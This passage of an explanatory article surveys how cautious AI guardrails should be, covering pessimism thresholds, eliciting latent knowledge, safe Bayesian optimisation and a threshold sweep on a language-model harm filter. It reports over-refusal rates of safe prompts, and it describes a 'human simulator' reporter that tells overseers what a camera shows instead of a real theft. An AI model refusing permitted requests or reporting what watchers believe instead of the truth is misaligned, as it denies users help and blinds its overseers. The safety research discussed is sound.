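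Selective pessimism requires a list of the questions that matter and enough data to teach the system what each one means. It fails when the danger isn't on the list. The system would be risk-neutral about an unlisted hole in the ferry's hull, just as it is about the angry god. Cohen and Hutter designed their agent to avoid disasters that nobody had listed, and selective pessimism gives up some of that protection.

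The chosen questions still need a plausibility threshold. For example, the theory that everything the agent says on a Tuesday is a lie would concern the protected question, and a low enough α would keep the agent silent every Tuesday.

### Making bad models more expensive

Cohen's second suggestion is to change the prior so that a less cautious threshold is enough. He draws on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and humans watch through a camera that a clever thief could fool. The humans train a "reporter" to tell them whether the diamond is still there.

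Two kinds of reporter can fit the training data. A "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe, so it misses any theft that the video doesn't show. Cohen proposes keeping several plausible reporters and treating the diamond as gone if any of them reports it missing. This works as long as one of them is a direct translator.

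The simpler the human simulator is relative to the translator, the more pessimistic the system must be. If the simulator's description is 20 bits shorter, a simplicity prior gives it about a million times the translator's weight, so α has to be below about one in a million to keep the translator in the set. If a change to the training method adds 15 bits to the simulator's description, the ratio falls to 32, and an α of 0.03 is low enough.

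The higher α also excludes many irrelevant alarms. A theory about Tuesday ferries that needs 12 more bits than the leading theory has about 0.02% of the leading theory's weight, so it passes the threshold when α is one in a million but not when α is 0.03. With the higher α, the system is less cautious about ferries but keeps its protection against theft.

This works only if designers can make false models more complex without doing the same to the true one. Cohen writes that many proposed solutions seem to make the bad reporter more complex, even though many fail to rule it out. This is an informal assessment, and he does not measure how many bits a proposal adds. He also argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one", which is true where doing nothing is safe.

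### What robust planning has measured

Other fields have used similar adjustable settings for longer. In robust planning, a planner at the most extreme setting considers every possible outcome, however improbable, and maximises the worst-case return. Cohen and Hutter, citing a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, report that Gaskett (2003) found this degree of pessimism more harmful than helpful in experiments.

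Gaskett tested a milder alternative, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it has a fixed probability of taking the worst action instead of the best. If the best next action is worth 10 and the worst is worth −100, the situation is worth 8.9 when that probability is 1%, and −1 when it is 10%. The agent can then accept a situation in which a disastrous mistake is possible but unlikely.

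*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes an adjustable level of pessimism for learning from a fixed dataset, from fully naive to fully pessimistic. Raising it reduces overestimates of a policy's value but adds underestimates. The best level can differ greatly between tasks. In *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the tuned weight on a penalty for uncertainty was 0.86 for a simulated humanoid, 0.53 for a four-legged "ant" and 0.34 for a two-legged walker. These separate weights worked considerably better than any of the shared values tested, and came close to a method that adjusted the weight during training. But they were tuned in simulation, where a robot can fall over thousands of times without causing harm.

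Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show that part of the usual caution is unnecessary. They study a planner that estimates transition probabilities from a fixed dataset. The standard method builds a region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence and plans for the worst case inside it. This method gives a valid lower limit on the value of every policy at once, although the planner will use only one.

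One method builds a smaller set of probabilities for the policies the planner is considering. It draws samples from the posterior and finds a value that each policy is very likely to meet or exceed under the true probabilities. The set only has to be large enough that its worst case for each policy is no higher than this value, so it doesn't have to contain the true probabilities.

In their simplest test, one action leads to one of five states worth 1 to 5, and they simulated 200 datasets of each size. A 95% guarantee allows the estimate to be too high 5% of the time. The estimate was too high 0% of the time with the standard regions and with Bayesian credible regions, and 5% of the time with the smaller sets, which also gave estimates closer to the true values. Planning with average transition probabilities gave the closest estimates but no meaningful safety guarantee.

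For a guardrail that judges a single action, this idea means discarding the most alarming 5% of the posterior and using the highest harm estimate that remains, which is known as value at risk. However, Petrik and Russell generated the true probabilities from the same prior that their method used, so the 5% rate only shows what happens when the prior is right. By contrast, the plausible set's guarantee holds for any true theory with enough prior weight.

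The smaller sets were still too cautious in larger problems. They had a 0% violation rate in a standard test called RiverSwim and in another where a manager controls a growing population. One likely reason is that the method divides the permitted 5% violation rate among all pairs of states and actions. The population problem has 20 states and two actions, so each pair gets only 0.125%. Petrik and Russell also suspect that taking the worst case separately for each pair adds to the caution. The same problem arises when a guardrail uses a different alarming theory for each action.

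### What safe optimisation has measured

The clearest evidence about replacing a guaranteed setting with a convenient one comes from safe Bayesian optimisation. Engineers use this method to tune a machine, such as a robot's controller, by testing parameter values on the hardware. Each test has to keep performance above a safety limit, or the machine may break.

The algorithm predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the performance of an untested setting. It treats the setting as safe only if the mean minus a certain number of standard deviations, called the confidence width, is above the limit. If the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 1 and the limit is 2, the setting passes at a width of 2 but fails at a width of 4. A larger width makes the algorithm more cautious, just as a lower α makes a guardrail more cautious.

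A theoretical formula gives a width that keeps every prediction valid with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. Early versions of the formula gave very large widths or were difficult to calculate, so engineers used constants such as 2, 3 or 4 instead, which removed the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt, the best-known family of these algorithms, had made this substitution.

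*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), an earlier and longer paper by the same group, tests whether this matters in practice. The researchers generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy datasets for each, then checked whether bounds with a width of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, but the number varied widely between functions. The researchers then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function.

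| Confidence width | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| From theory, with the correct norm and δ = 1% | 0 |
| From theory, with the norm set too low and δ = 1% | 1,338 |

With δ = 1%, about 100 violations would have been acceptable, so the theoretical width was still more cautious than necessary, but it was usable. A newer formula gives uncertainty bands only slightly wider than those from the common constants, and the algorithm performed well with it. In this case, the newer formula removed much of the overcaution without weakening the guarantee.

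The norm in the last row of the table is the remaining problem. Like the prior weight of the true theory, its value is unknown, and the guarantee depends on it. The algorithm becomes unsafe if the engineer sets the limit on the norm too low, and it can become unable to certify any new setting as safe if the limit is much too high. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable limit from what they usually know about a machine.

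Another proposal is to assume a limit on how fast performance can change between nearby settings. Suppose a test gives a performance of 5, the measurement error is at most 0.5, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The true performance at the tested setting is then at least 4.5. If safety requires a performance of at least 3, every setting within 0.75 units is safe. This is certain, rather than just highly probable, as long as the limits on error and rate of change both hold.

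The confidence width now affects only which safe setting the algorithm tests next, so engineers can tune it freely. They can also often estimate the limit on the rate of change from physics or detailed simulations. The equivalent for a guardrail would be to base safety on an assumption that experts can check rather than on the prior weight of an unknown theory. But like Plaut and colleagues' local generalization, the assumption excludes abrupt disasters.

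In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm but estimate it from data, with statistical guarantees. They report better safety and performance than existing methods in tests on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Such an estimate still needs assumptions about the function, because a finite number of measurements can't rule out a sharp drop between them.

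Some engineers set the threshold according to the stakes. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* notes that if a robot's crash means only a failed trial, a few crashes may be acceptable because bolder exploration can find better settings. Failures are less acceptable when a crash would destroy the robot or when the algorithm is tuning a patient's therapy. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) builds a similar choice into its algorithm. When the required probability of safety is low, the algorithm adds the confidence width to the mean instead of subtracting it. For example, if a 30% chance of safety is enough, a setting can pass even if its predicted mean is half a standard deviation below the limit.

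In hardware tuning, a larger width reduces violations but typically requires more tests, a trade-off that *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes as unavoidable. Most violations happen while the algorithm is deliberately testing the edge of the region it estimates to be safe. For safety-critical machines, the paper recommends adding physical interlocks and emergency shutdown conditions, so that safety doesn't depend on the width alone.

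### A threshold sweep on a language-model guardrail

Tests of language-model guardrails are larger, but they usually vary the rejection threshold C, not α. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. Jev scored prompts for harmfulness before a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could answer them. It gives each prompt a single score, so the test has no set of theories and no plausibility threshold.

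The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

| Block prompts with a score of at least | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |

Most of the safety gain came with little overcaution. Lowering the threshold further, from 0.765 to 0.50, blocked about 16 more harmful prompts but also 17 more safe ones. The figures for harmful prompts count any answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe. One of the researchers checked 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

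The effect of the threshold depended on which harmful prompts the researchers used. Prompts from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, had an average score of 0.98, so almost any threshold blocked them. The harmful prompts from XSTest, which pairs them with similar-sounding safe ones, averaged 0.87. At a threshold of 0.50, the system answered 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts and 7.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts. A designer who tuned the guardrail only on AdvBench could choose a threshold that was much too permissive for less obviously harmful requests.

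Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a second check for prompts with intermediate scores. The language model answered these prompts, and Jev scored each answer separately. With the original settings, the system answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones, which was worse than the single threshold of 0.765. After tuning, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts at the same refusal rate. This small advantage did not appear on held-out prompts.

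The held-out test also shows how imprecise tuning can be. The researchers chose a threshold on 60% of the prompts, with a limit of 10% on refusals of safe prompts. On the remaining 40%, the system refused 14 of the 100 safe prompts. A true refusal rate of 10% would produce 14 or more refusals about 12% of the time, so the excess may be due to chance. The correction from conformal risk control would have made little difference, because it would have permitted 14 refusals instead of 15 among the 150 safe prompts used for tuning.

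As of October 2026, no one appears to have run a comparable test of α on a language-model guardrail. That includes LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI systems.
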